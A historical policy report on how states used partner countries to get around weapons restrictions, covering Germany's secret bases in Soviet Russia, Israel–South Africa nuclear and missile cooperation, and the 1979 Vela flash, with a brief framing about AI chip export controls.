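# Developing restricted weapons in partner countries, and what the record suggests for frontier AI

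## What restricted the weapons work, and an early precedent in Soviet Russia

Governments have tried for more than a century to restrict who can obtain certain weapons, using treaties, embargoes, inspections and export controls. Most of these measures apply only in a particular place. Inspectors may enter factories in one country, for example, and customs officers stop goods at one border. A government that still wants the weapon can therefore develop it in a partner country that the restrictions don't cover or that is willing to ignore them.

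Three such partnerships are documented well enough in public to study. Israel and South Africa exchanged nuclear materials in the 1970s and later worked together on missiles. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq tried in the 1980s to build a ballistic missile called the Condor II. In the 1990s Pakistan bought missiles from North Korea, and North Korea obtained Pakistani centrifuge technology for enriching uranium. The question now arises again with artificial intelligence, because a company that cannot lawfully buy the best chips may still be able to train a model on chips in a third country's data centre.

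In this report, the sponsor is the state or company that wants the restricted work done and supplies money, people, technology or orders. The host is the state on whose territory the work, testing or computing takes place. In a joint programme, one state can be both sponsor and host. A front company, which hides who is buying, paying or managing, often acts as an intermediary between the two.

### Four ways to use a partner

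The simplest arrangement is to move the work abroad. The sponsor sets up a laboratory, factory or training school in the host country and sends its own people to run it, so inspectors at home find little. But the host sees all of the work and will want a share of it, and the presence of several hundred foreigners in a provincial town needs an explanation.

A sponsor can also keep design and production at home and only test abroad. This suits missiles because engineers can build them indoors but need hundreds of kilometres of empty land or sea to fly them, and a launch is far easier for outsiders to spot than a workshop. A small country with hostile neighbours has a particular reason to test from another country's coast. Israel's use of a missile range in South Africa is an example.

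Partners can also build the same plant in several countries, as the Condor II partners set out to do. Losing one site then does not end the programme. But each plant needs its own machines and suppliers, so there are more shipments that a customs service might notice.

Partner countries need no shared site to swap finished technology that each has mastered at home. Pakistan and North Korea are the usual example, though Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf insisted that his country had paid for its missiles with money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a study of trade between the two countries. Swaps are hard to reverse because closing a site in one country does not remove the drawings and sample parts that the other already has.

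Real programmes mix these arrangements, and the German–Soviet one described below mixed at least three. The distinctions are still useful because the arrangements leave different traces. Resident foreigners reveal one kind, while a launch, a run of duplicate orders or a series of unusual cargo flights reveals another.

### The UN embargo on South Africa

The oldest restraint in the three cases applied only to South Africa, whose government enforced racial segregation under apartheid. On 7 August 1963, UN Security Council Resolution 181 (1963) called upon all states to stop selling and shipping arms, ammunition and military vehicles to the country. That December, Security Council Resolution 182 (1963) extended the call to equipment and materials for making arms there. Both resolutions were requests, and *Non-mandatory UN arms embargo on South Africa*, a summary by the Stockholm peace research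 institute SIPRI, lists the measure as the first voluntary arms embargo the Council agreed. It remained voluntary after another resolution in July 1970 urged states to apply it without conditions.

The arms embargo on South Africa became mandatory on 4 November 1977, when the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 418 (1977) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every member state. States had to stop providing South Africa with weapons, spare parts and licences to manufacture arms. A separate paragraph forbade any cooperation with South Africa "in the manufacture and development of nuclear weapons".

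The wording was weak in places. For contracts and licences that already existed, the Council only called on governments to review them "with a view to terminating them". The general ban covered what others provided to South Africa but, apart from the nuclear paragraph, it did not cover what South Africa provided to others, including the use of its land. A sponsor that flew its own missile from a South African range and took the data home had therefore arguably supplied South Africa with nothing, though it clearly had supplied something if it left missile technology behind in exchange for using the range.

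### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Its text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), defines nuclear-weapon states as parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them and not to seek or receive help in making them.

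The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which it tries to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Article III applies safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". The last phrase suggests that the drafters had considered foreign territory. On paper, a party could not escape its obligations by moving a plant to another country.

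In practice, much depended on what the state chose to declare. *Legally bound*, an IAEA explainer by Liou, describes the comprehensive agreement that is standard for treaty members, under which the state must declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use and the agency verifies it. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model protocol with wider powers, such as short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, but states had to accept it separately. By then much of the activity in the three cases was over.

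States outside the treaty had much lighter duties. Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only the materials and facilities they list. They do not cover plants that a state builds itself and does not list. Pakistan's uranium-enrichment plant at Kahuta was one such plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2001).

The treaty did affect countries outside it indirectly. Its members may not supply uranium, or equipment specially designed for producing bomb-usable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. Israel and South Africa had made no such promise, since both were outside the treaty until South Africa joined in 1991. This partly explains why each was useful to the other.

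The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so a member may run centrifuges under safeguards. In a separate 1992 declaration with South Korea, North Korea promised to have no enrichment plant. Its better-known 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, did not directly address enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty also lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

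### The missile regime

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit missiles. That gap remained until 16 April 1987, when the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a political arrangement among supplier states. By its own description, the MTCR is not a treaty, imposes no legally binding obligations and has no provisions for verification.

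The Missile Technology Control Regime centers on Category I, which covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the founders considered 500 kg the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km the shortest distance at which a strategic strike made sense. Members are to refuse Category I exports in nearly all cases, whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and they may not export factories for such systems at all. Each government still makes its own export decisions, and no member can veto another's sale.

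The MTCR guidelines control transfers beyond a government's "jurisdiction or control". They do not restrict what a country develops with its own engineers, so the regime affected a developer only when a supplier in a member state refused to sell to it. Such refusals could still hurt a programme that lacked know-how, and the Arms Control Association counts the end of Condor II among the regime's successes.

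### American sanctions laws

American law also imposed penalties, and Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* lists the amendments that applied to Pakistan. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off most American aid to countries trading in enrichment equipment outside safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 extended the cutoff to other countries, including non-nuclear-weapon states that exploded a nuclear device. The Pressler amendment of 1985 allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified every year that it had no nuclear device.

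How strictly the United States applied these laws to Pakistan depended on what else it wanted from the country. *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (LePoer 2001) traces the changes in aid. President Carter suspended military aid in April 1979 over the secret enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration negotiated a five-year package worth $3.2 billion, and Congress gave the president power to waive the Symington rule for six years. A $4 billion package followed in 1986. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988, and in October 1990 President Bush could not make the Pressler certification. Most economic aid and all military aid stopped. Pakistan had ordered 71 F-16 fighters, had paid $658 million for 28 of them, and received none. The United States already knew about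 the Pakistani programme before 1990, and the main change was that it had become more willing to accept the consequences of objecting.

These amendments relied on restricting aid, which has little effect on a state that receives none. *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (Rennack 2001) describes a law Congress enacted in November 1990 that penalises any person or firm, American or foreign, whose trade in MTCR-listed items helps a country outside the regime to get missiles. Those responsible for the most serious transfers lose American government contracts and arms-export licences for at least two years, and may also lose access to the American market. The president can waive the penalty on national security grounds. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on one Pakistani and eleven Chinese entities for transfers of missile technology, and it sanctioned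 Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories several times.

### What "barred" meant for each state

The table sets out where the seven states stood. It leaves out the 1990 missile law, which could reach firms in any of them.

| State | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MTCR | UN embargo or American proliferation sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined; safeguards on listed items only | Not a member; has pledged to follow the export rules | None aimed at it; like all states, forbidden to arm South Africa from November 1977 |
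| South Africa | Joined July 1991 | Member from 1995 | UN arms embargo, voluntary from August 1963, mandatory from November 1977 |
| Argentina | Joined February 1995 | Member from 1993 | None aimed at it |
| Egypt | Signed 1968, ratified February 1981 | Not a member | None aimed at it |
| Iraq | Ratified October 1969 | Not a member | None during the joint missile work; American sanctions act in 1990 |
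| Pakistan | Never joined; safeguards on listed items only | Not a member | American aid cut in April 1979, restored from 1981, cut again in October 1990; missile sanctions August 1993 |
| North Korea | Joined December 1985, announced withdrawal January 2003 | Not a member | American sanctions of one form or another for close to fifty years by 2006 |

"Evading a ban" is too strong a description for most of the seven countries. Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither broke it by building nuclear weapons, and South Africa did not join until 1991. Only Iraq had promised throughout the period not to build nuclear weapons. Egypt made that promise binding in 1981, and North Korea did so in 1985.

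None of the restraints in the table forbade Argentina, Egypt and Iraq to develop the Condor II while they were dividing up the work, so they did not need a partner's territory to make the missile legal. Their obstacle after April 1987 was that firms in seven rich countries were no longer supposed to sell them the parts. Working in a partner's territory helped them get around these supplier restrictions, share the cost and keep the project secret.

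Of the three cases, the embargo on South Africa came closest to a prohibition on everyone, but it bound the states that might supply South Africa, not South Africa itself. None of the three involved a state that was itself forbidden to have the weapons and had foreign inspectors on its soil to check, but a case from the 1920s did.

### Germany's bases in Soviet Russia, 1921–1933

After the First World War, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from producing aircraft, heavy artillery, armoured vehicles, submarines and chemical weapons. An Inter-Allied Control Commission sent inspectors to make sure that Germany dismantled its arms industry and destroyed its stockpiles.

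Their business was with German factories, not with Soviet Russia, which the victors had not invited to the peace conference and whose government was openly hostile to the settlement. The historian Johnson recounts in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* that General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army (the Reichswehr), wanted to move banned industries there. The Soviets wanted capital, engineers and modern designs. From 1921 a secret army office helped German firms take on Soviet plants, and from 1922 the army put its own money into some of these plants, including an aircraft works that the Junkers company ran outside Moscow. Most of the ventures had disappointing results.

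The joint bases did better:

- Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, was an airfield that the Germans leased in 1925. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years, and German manufacturers sent forbidden prototypes for testing.
- Tomka, in the Saratov region, was a site for poison gas research. It replaced an earlier one at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, to which German chemists had travelled as supposed employees of a society for agricultural products.
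- Kama, at Kazan, opened in 1927 as a tank school. It trained more than 200 German and Soviet students, and companies such as Krupp and Daimler developed prototypes there.

The Soviet hosts received training and technology in return. They also stole blueprints when they thought the Germans were holding back, according to *Sowing the Wind*, a War on the Rocks article by the same historian.

The owner of Junkers, a contractor disgruntled after heavy losses on its Moscow factory, leaked details of the secret work to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that munitions had been shipped from Russia to Germany. The German cabinet, which had known little of what its army was doing, fell in a vote of no confidence.

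Exposure turned the work from an army secret into something closer to government policy. The Allies withdrew the Control Commission from Germany the following month, at British request. The commission wrote in its final report that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The two armies paused their work, then expanded it after more revelations in early 1928, now with the approval of Stalin in Moscow and Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann in Berlin.

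Johnson attributes the lack of a response to the Allies' politics. British leaders tended to sympathise with Germany, Americans were indifferent, firms in both countries saw business opportunities, and France would not act alone. Ignorance does not explain the inaction, since Landmann and Bastkowski conclude from the records of Polish military intelligence that it had understood the cooperation accurately in the first half of the decade. The inspectors could not have followed the work to Lipetsk, but their governments could have penalised Germany for it and chose not to.

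Cooperation peaked in 1931, with hundreds of people at the three main bases. By then Germany had dozens of aircraft prototypes, new tank designs and officers who knew how to use them. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and let most of the bases run for one more training season before closing them, partly out of hostility to the Soviet Union and partly because he now felt able to do the same work in Germany.

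## Israel and South Africa: the secret agreements and nuclear exchanges of the 1970s

Unlike Germany in the 1920s, Israel and South Africa were under no treaty ban on the weapons they wanted, but they had trouble with suppliers. Israel could not buy much uranium without facing awkward questions about what it was for, and the governments that had sold South Africa arms and reactor fuel were ceasing to do so.

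### What each side had to offer

Israel got its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, from France under a 1957 agreement that both governments knew was not purely peaceful. France supplied only some of the fuel. *The Unspoken Alliance* (2010), by the journalist Sasha Polakow-Suransky, draws on thousands of pages of South African files and describes Israel's search for the rest in the chapter *The Atomic Bond*. South African officials at first refused to sell more than a token quantity of uranium, because Israel would not accept inspections and they suspected it wanted a bomb. In 1962 they agreed to sell ten tons of yellowcake (uranium concentrate).

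A 1965 bilateral agreement covered further shipments. Israel promised to keep the uranium in sealed stores, not to use it for weapons or weapons research, and to admit South African inspectors once a year. The IAEA was not involved. J. P. Hugo, an official of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, inspected the uranium in 1966 and found it in welded drums. By 1976 the stock in Israel had grown to about 500 tons. Because only South Africa had the right to inspect the uranium, it could release Israel from its promise without asking anyone else.

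Israel meanwhile sought uranium without such conditions. In 1968 its intelligence service, the Mossad, bought a ship through a Liberian front company and loaded it at Antwerp with 200 tons of yellowcake, supposedly for a paint company in Milan. The cargo went to an Israeli naval vessel off Cyprus instead.

South Africa had uranium, money and a long, thinly populated coast, but few allies and few advanced weapons. Hutton writes in *Siege, Survival and Alliance* that its position worsened in 1974, when the UN General Assembly excluded it and a change of regime in Portugal opened the way to independence for Angola and Mozambique, which had shielded it to the north. In 1975 the United States suspended fuel shipments for South Africa's research reactor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

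Israel had about a dozen nuclear weapons by the time of the October 1973 war, and it was making a ballistic missile, the Jericho. The war left its armed forces short of equipment and money. The historian Avner Cohen argued at a debate summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Pariahs* (2010) that this gave the Israeli military its own interest in South Africa as a customer. *In 1974 CIA Claimed Israeli Nuclear Missiles Could Hit Neighbors* (2018) quotes a 1974 estimate in which American analysts thought that exports could help keep the Jericho production line open, and noted Israel's close ties to South Africa. They doubted that Israel would openly help anyone develop nuclear weapons, because it depended so heavily on American military supplies.

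### The papers of 1975

The claim that Israel offered South Africa nuclear warheads rests on four South African documents from the spring and early summer of 1975. The London *Guardian* published them in May 2010, when Polakow-Suransky's book came out, under a headline stating that Israel had offered to sell nuclear weapons.

The first is a memorandum about the Jericho missile from Lieutenant-General R. F. Armstrong, the chief of the defence staff, to the head of the South African Defence Force. The South African History Archive, which obtained its release in 2003, outlines the argument in *Declassified documents on apartheid South Africa* (2010). Armstrong feared that a hostile African state might get a nuclear weapon from China and that the United States would not come to South Africa's aid. The 1973 war had shown how vulnerable aircraft were to modern air defences, so he wanted a missile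 or a guided glide bomb, and he thought even a few Jerichos would be worth their high cost. He wrote that the warheads would have to be nuclear, either made in South Africa or, in words quoted by The Independent, "acquired elsewhere".

SAHA dates this memorandum 21 March, while Polakow-Suransky and The Independent date it 31 March. The difference matters because senior defence officials from the two countries met on 31 March and discussed a transfer of Jericho missiles. If Armstrong wrote the memorandum that day, he was probably responding to a proposal the Israelis had just made. If he wrote it earlier, he was setting out what South Africa wanted before anyone had offered it. Polakow-Suransky relies on the memorandum and the meeting sharing a date when he discusses the documents in *The Unspoken Alliance*, a Democracy Now! interview named after his book.

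The second document is the minutes of that 31 March meeting. In his book, Polakow-Suransky writes that the Israelis formally offered some of their "nuclear-capable Jericho missiles", a phrase that doesn't establish whether warheads were included. Earlier accounts based on interviews also described a Jericho offer. In *Israel and the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2004) concluded that Armstrong's memorandum corroborated these accounts and made the further claim about warheads more credible. He also called Armstrong's strategic reasoning "rather paranoid and crude".

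The third document is the agreement that Shimon Peres, Israel's defence minister, signed with P. W. Botha, his South African counterpart. The archive record, *Israel-South Africa Agreement (ISSA)* (1975), dates it to 3 April, while SAHA gives 30 March. The agreement was also known as SECMENT. One clause made "the very existence of this agreement" secret, and another barred either side from renouncing it alone, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuke talks ‘above Pik Botha’s pay-grade’* (2010). The archive's summary says the agreement covered nuclear cooperation, but Polakow-Suransky and SAHA both say it covered military ties in general. The two ministries hid these ties even from their own diplomats. Polakow-Suransky told the newspaper that a wall inside Israel's embassy in South Africa separated the defence mission from the diplomats, and that even the ambassador did not cross it. Decades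 later, Israel's defence ministry tried to stop South Africa from releasing the agreement, objecting especially to disclosure of the signature and date. South African officials released it with a few lines blacked out.

Botha and Peres met again that summer. According to the South African record quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Avner Cohen on Israel and South Africa* (2010), Botha was interested in a limited number of units of "Chalet", apparently a code name for the Jericho, provided he could have the correct payload. Peres replied that "the correct payload was available in three sizes". Botha thanked him and said he would ask for advice.

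Even the date of this conversation is uncertain. Polakow-Suransky places it in Switzerland on 4 June, but The Independent reported it as part of the March meeting. The archive record *Meeting Minutes Regarding ISSA (Israel-South Africa Agreement)* (1975) describes minutes dated 30 June from a third meeting under the agreement, at which the two ministers discussed missile delivery systems. This is probably the same conversation, but the published descriptions don't confirm it.

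The *Guardian* took the three sizes to mean conventional, chemical and nuclear warheads. Peres, by then Israel's president, replied that the story had "no basis in reality" and that no Israeli document or signature showed such negotiations. Polakow-Suransky accepts that the minutes are South African and that no Israeli signed them. Waldo Stumpf, who led the dismantling of South Africa's weapons programme, doubted that either country would have seriously considered such a sale so soon after India's 1974 nuclear test had alarmed the world.

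In *Yitzhak Rabin would have opposed sale of nuclear weapons*, Cohen (2010) took a position in between. He accepted that the papers were authentic and that the two ministers were discussing nuclear weapons in euphemisms, but he denied that there was an offer. Peres had no authority to sell a warhead, and Cohen believed that Prime Minister Rabin and the head of the nuclear programme would both have refused. In May 2010 he described the exchange as a probe by the South Africans. By the Carnegie debate in June his view had shifted considerably, and he thought it more likely that Peres had raised the subject himself, without permission, as a trial balloon.

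The text supports less than the *Guardian*'s headline. South African commanders wanted nuclear warheads for any Jericho they bought, and Botha asked for an unnamed payload. Peres did not turn him down. But "sizes" is an odd word for three different kinds of weapon, and the passage contains no price, quantity or promise. Polakow-Suransky calls his reading "an interpretation", and at the Carnegie debate he agreed there is no evidence of an explicit offer. His narrower claim, that the South Africans believed they had received an offer, fits the documents well. They did not take it up, partly because of the cost and partly because they thought they could build a bomb themselves.

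### Yellowcake for tritium

The two countries did complete a different nuclear deal, which came to light through a quarrel over money. Johann Blaauw, a retired South African air force brigadier, had acted as a go-between with Israel. In October 1987 prosecutors charged him with trying to extort mining concessions from Fanie Botha, a former minister of mines. The court heard the case in secret and acquitted him in 1989. The Mail & Guardian's *FW de Klerk's three lies* (1994) gave South African readers details that February, a week after the government threatened another newspaper with an interdict to stop it printing the story.

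According to the court record, an Israeli involved in clandestine nuclear purchases approached Blaauw in 1976 and asked for yellowcake. Prime Minister John Vorster and his intelligence chief agreed to supply 50 tons. The minister of mines resisted, and Fanie Botha took over the post with instructions to complete the deal. The intelligence chief then asked for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can increase the force of a nuclear explosion. Israel supplied 30 grams in 1977, and South Africa sent two more consignments of yellowcake, one of 50 tons and one of 500. The Israelis also gave Blaauw $1 million as a gift, which he used to keep Botha, who was close to bankruptcy, in office.

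Polakow-Suransky says instead that the 500 tons were already in Israel and that South Africa lifted the safeguards on them in 1976. Fanie Botha told him that the Israelis "couldn't use it unless South Africa lifted them". Botha is a poor witness, since the judge in the Blaauw case had found that "no reliance can be placed on his evidence". But Polakow-Suransky also found Botha's itinerary for a visit to Israel in July 1976, on Israeli defence ministry letterhead. Botha met Rabin, Peres and the head of nuclear research on what the press understood to be a trip about mining ventures. The two accounts may well describe the same 500 tons, with the court treating the lifting of safeguards as a delivery. The exchange is well established, and Liberman counts nuclear materials among the areas where the evidence of cooperation is firm, but the tonnage is less certain.

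It is also unclear how much of this broke any rule, since both countries were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the UN embargo became binding only in late 1977. The only restriction on the uranium came from the 1965 agreement, and South Africa could waive it.

Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, reports that all of South Africa's completed weapons were of a simple type that did not use tritium. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the IAEA's 1993 team in South Africa with clearance to examine the designs. His history contradicts some popular accounts, including The Globalist's *How Israel Helped a Then Rogue State Go Nuclear*, which relies on the retired CIA officer Tyler Drumheller and describes the tritium as part of the bombs' triggering mechanism. Scientists at the Pelindaba nuclear centre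 near Pretoria did study a more powerful version that would have used tritium, but they made little progress, and the project ended in 1985. From August 1987 the centre put the tritium to commercial use, including in small lights that need no electricity.

Kelley gives the declared purchase as 19.92 grams, not 30. The inspectors could not check the figure with the seller because South Africa had forbidden them to investigate foreign suppliers. A rough check is possible because tritium decays into helium-3, with a half-life of just over twelve years. Twenty grams bought in 1977 would have produced about 12 grams of helium-3 by 1993, and 30 grams would have produced about 18. South Africa declared about 10 grams of helium-3, which fits the smaller purchase better, though some gas may have escaped or left with the tritium in the lights.

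President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, nor provided any. The exchange with Israel makes that claim hard to defend. However, his office later said, correctly, that the country's bombs had contained no tritium.

There is much less evidence that Israel helped to design those bombs. Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who revealed Israel's programme in 1986, said that South African scientists had come to Dimona on exchanges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa’s Nuclear Autopsy*. Liberman considers the evidence on weapons technology circumstantial, and the Institute for Science and International Security thinks it suggests Israel did not help significantly with the design.

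### The Kalahari test site

South Africa's own programme included a test site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. The government approved a shaft there in 1974, and by November 1976 workers had finished two, the deeper of which reached 391 metres. The Atomic Energy Board planned a rehearsal for September 1977 that would have lowered a device and all its cables into a shaft. The device would almost certainly have contained no enriched uranium, because Kelley found that South Africa had none available yet.

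A Soviet satellite spotted the drilling, and in August 1977 the Soviet Union alerted the United States. US intelligence soon confirmed the find. A South African official told Kelley that a small aircraft flew over the site one day in September and that the order to leave came the next evening. The crew dismantled the site overnight and buried much of the equipment in case foreign inspectors arrived. If the August and September dates are both right, preparations continued for some weeks after the discovery.

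The Soviet Union left the protests to the United States. In October 1977 Vorster assured President Carter that South Africa had not developed a nuclear explosive and did not intend to, and American diplomats began a long effort to persuade it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States also cancelled its agreement to supply fuel for the research reactor.

American officials were much gentler with Israel. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, published documents showing that in August 1977 the American ambassador asked the Israeli government for "full and complete information" on its nuclear cooperation with South Africa. The foreign ministry's director general replied that Israel had never cooperated with South Africa in developing nuclear weapons, but he avoided the rest of the question, leaving out the uranium and the tritium. State Department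 officials noticed that the reply was incomplete and worried that it left room for indirect help or for cooperation in testing a device. In September, Carter decided not to press the matter for the time being. Gerard Smith, his ambassador for non-proliferation, warned that if awkward connections emerged later, the United States would find it hard to explain why it had accepted such a reserved answer.

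The discovery of its test site forced South Africa to abandon the rehearsal, but it kept developing the bomb. The government blamed the scientists for poor security and moved the weapons work to Armscor, the state arms company, which built a new, better-hidden plant near Pretoria. A decade later, Armscor built a garage-like building over the deeper shaft at the test site so that a test would remain possible.

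### The flash of 22 September 1979

Two years after the Kalahari discovery, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light from an area 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a brief, intense flash and then a longer one, and the Vela satellites were built to detect that pattern. They had reported it 41 times before, and other data had confirmed an explosion each time, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). This signal was flawed because the brightness readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed by more than their usual ratio for the second flash.

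Three scientists whom the CIA consulted concluded in October 1979 that the satellite's signal was consistent with a nuclear explosion of 1.5 to 2 kilotons. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favor of an explosion. The White House then appointed a larger panel under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked it to consider natural causes and false alarms. In May 1980 the panel, which included Garwin, found that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event". It thought a small meteoroid had more likely struck the satellite and thrown off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

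The panel's conclusion was also convenient for Carter. He had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel only six months before the flash, and proof of an Israeli test would have forced him to make a decision about sanctions. This doesn't show that the panel was wrong, but it helps explain why Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called its report a "whitewash". Many government scientists rejected the meteoroid theory on technical grounds. Analysts at SRI International, a research contractor, calculated that the two-meteoroid scenarios they examined would produce such a signal about once in a billion years.

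The most important contrary evidence was a signal in underwater sound recordings, which the US Naval Research Laboratory traced to the neighbourhood of the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession in the sub-Antarctic Indian Ocean. Varona told the State Department that the sounds were of a kind unique to nuclear explosions at sea. The laboratory's report remains secret, so outsiders know its findings mainly from second-hand accounts. A British diplomat, however, reported that recordings from Rarotonga, in the South Pacific, had shown nothing.

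The search for fallout mostly failed. American aircraft found none, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm. But a researcher found iodine-131 in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in November 1979. Nuclear fission produces this isotope, and half of it decays in about eight days, so it could not have been left over from tests years earlier. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) reanalysed the fallout and underwater sound data and concluded that they supported a low-yield test.

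Wright and De Geer had already re-examined the light signal in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). They traced the panel's doubts to a mismatch between the two sensors, which they attribute to the abnormal background readings of an ageing satellite. Solar panels covered most of the satellite's surface, so debris from a meteoroid collision would mostly have flown away from the sensors' field of view. Richard Muller, the youngest member of the White House panel, still put the chance of a nuclear event "as close to zero as it gets" in 2019, according to *The Vela Incident*, an overview on Space.com. A 2022 study of satellite data from about 17 minutes after the flash found a disturbance in the ozone layer that was consistent with a shock wave. On the published evidence, a test now looks considerably more likely than a meteoroid, though the case still relies on agreement between several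 weak signals.

South Africa was the first country suspected of carrying it out, because of its location and the Kalahari site, but it probably did not have enough enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* records that a chemical accident shut down the country's enrichment plant in August 1979. Stumpf maintained that South Africa had no complete device with enriched uranium until that November, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, and the IAEA team that examined the plant's records supported the claim that there had not been enough for a test. Drumheller, the CIA officer behind the story about tritium in the bombs, later wrote that his sources had "incontrovertible evidence" of a South African test, but the enrichment records are a good reason to doubt him on this too.

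Israel had the weapons and the expertise. In February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested at sea near southern Africa, and Stansfield Turner, his CIA director, later said that he had always thought so. If they were right, South Africa could have hosted the test just by opening a port, keeping other ships away and saying nothing. When IAEA inspectors asked about the flash in 1993, senior South African officials repeatedly answered that their programme had never used information from any nuclear test. That careful wording does not rule out help with another country's test, although officials added in private that South Africa had not conducted a test itself. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, said in 1994 that the flash came from a joint operation with Israel, but he had heard this only through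 unofficial channels.

Smith, who suspected a joint operation for the rest of the decade, had told a congressional committee in October 1979 that there was no evidence against either South Africa or Israel. Burr and Cohen believe that Israel probably carried out a test, but they had still found no document that proved it when they published Smith's files in 2016. Sixteen papers in those files were still classified at the time.

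## Israel and South Africa: the missile range, American pressure and disclosure, 1980–1995

South Africa never bought the Jericho missiles that its defence minister had discussed with Shimon Peres in 1975, but it still wanted a missile. In February 1979 a South African major general named Gleeson spent five days in Israel. The South African Defence Force's *Report on Special Visit to Israel* (1979) connects his business there with a long-range surface-to-surface missile.

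South Africa would have struggled to build a longer-range missile alone. Armscor had made only short-range battlefield weapons, and according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*, the country had little if any experience with the engines, propellant and guidance that a longer-range missile needs. In 1978 Armscor set up a missile subsidiary, Kentron, with a staff of 1,600. Apparently it chose to work from Israeli designs with Israeli help instead of buying finished missiles. The CIA's *South Africa* (1990), a secret paper on how the country evaded the arms embargo, similarly listed its ballistic missiles as under development since the early 1980s "with Israeli cooperation".

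### The range at Overberg

Armscor built a test range at Overberg, on the coast near the southern tip of Africa. A company spokesman said in June 1989 that construction had gone on over the previous six years.

The best evidence about who worked there comes from South African military papers of 1984, which Polakow-Suransky described in his Democracy Now! interview. A group of Israelis with more experience of rocketry was about to move to South Africa to work on the range. The papers instructed South African officials to go to Israel first, interview all of them and check their cover stories, because they would need a plausible reason for being in a small seaside town. According to his book, hundreds of Israelis worked at the range.

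South Africans also travelled to Israel. A memorandum of 8 November 1984 by the head of the South African Military Intelligence Service (1984) deals with the security of South African staff, families, documents and projects there. Ten years later, a spokesman for a group of South African scientists claimed that 200 South Africans had secretly worked on a missile programme in Israel between 1989 and 1992. The scientists were trying to get money from the government at the time, so their claim is weaker evidence than the memorandum.

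These sources establish that Israelis worked at Overberg and that both governments hid it, but they are much less helpful on what the Israelis were building.

### Missiles and satellite launchers

South Africa said officially that it was running a civilian space programme. NTI lists four rockets. The RSA-1 and RSA-2 were missiles with ranges of 1,100 km and 1,900 km and a payload of 1,500 kg, well above the Category I missile thresholds. The RSA-3 was a satellite launcher, and the larger RSA-4 was still in development when the programme ended.

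NTI considers the RSA-2 either a licensed copy of Israel's Jericho-2 missile or a close imitation. It also reports that the RSA-3 used the same motors as the Shavit, which put Israel's first satellite into orbit in September 1988. An American official told the Wisconsin Project that the RSA-4 was also built around those motors. NTI relies mainly on a UN study and on Encyclopedia Astronautica, a reference work on spaceflight, and none of these claims comes from published South African design papers. The resemblance is well attested, but we can only infer how much of the hardware Israel shipped and how much South Africa made from Israeli drawings.

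The space programme was partly real. The CIA paper describes South African interest in an imaging satellite, which would have let the country watch troop movements in neighbouring states, and Encyclopedia Astronautica calls the programme both a cover for the missile work and a supplement to it. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead. Henry Sokolski, a Pentagon official who later negotiated with South Africa over the programme, recalled President Kennedy's explanation that the only difference between a space rocket and a nuclear missile was "attitude" (*Ending South Africa's Rocket Program*, 1993).

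Armscor seems to have been more open with its own government. According to a history of the military relationship that NTI quotes, the company told the South African cabinet in 1987 that it could use an Israeli design to build a missile able to hit a target in Nairobi "within 300 yards", a level of accuracy that launching a satellite does not require.

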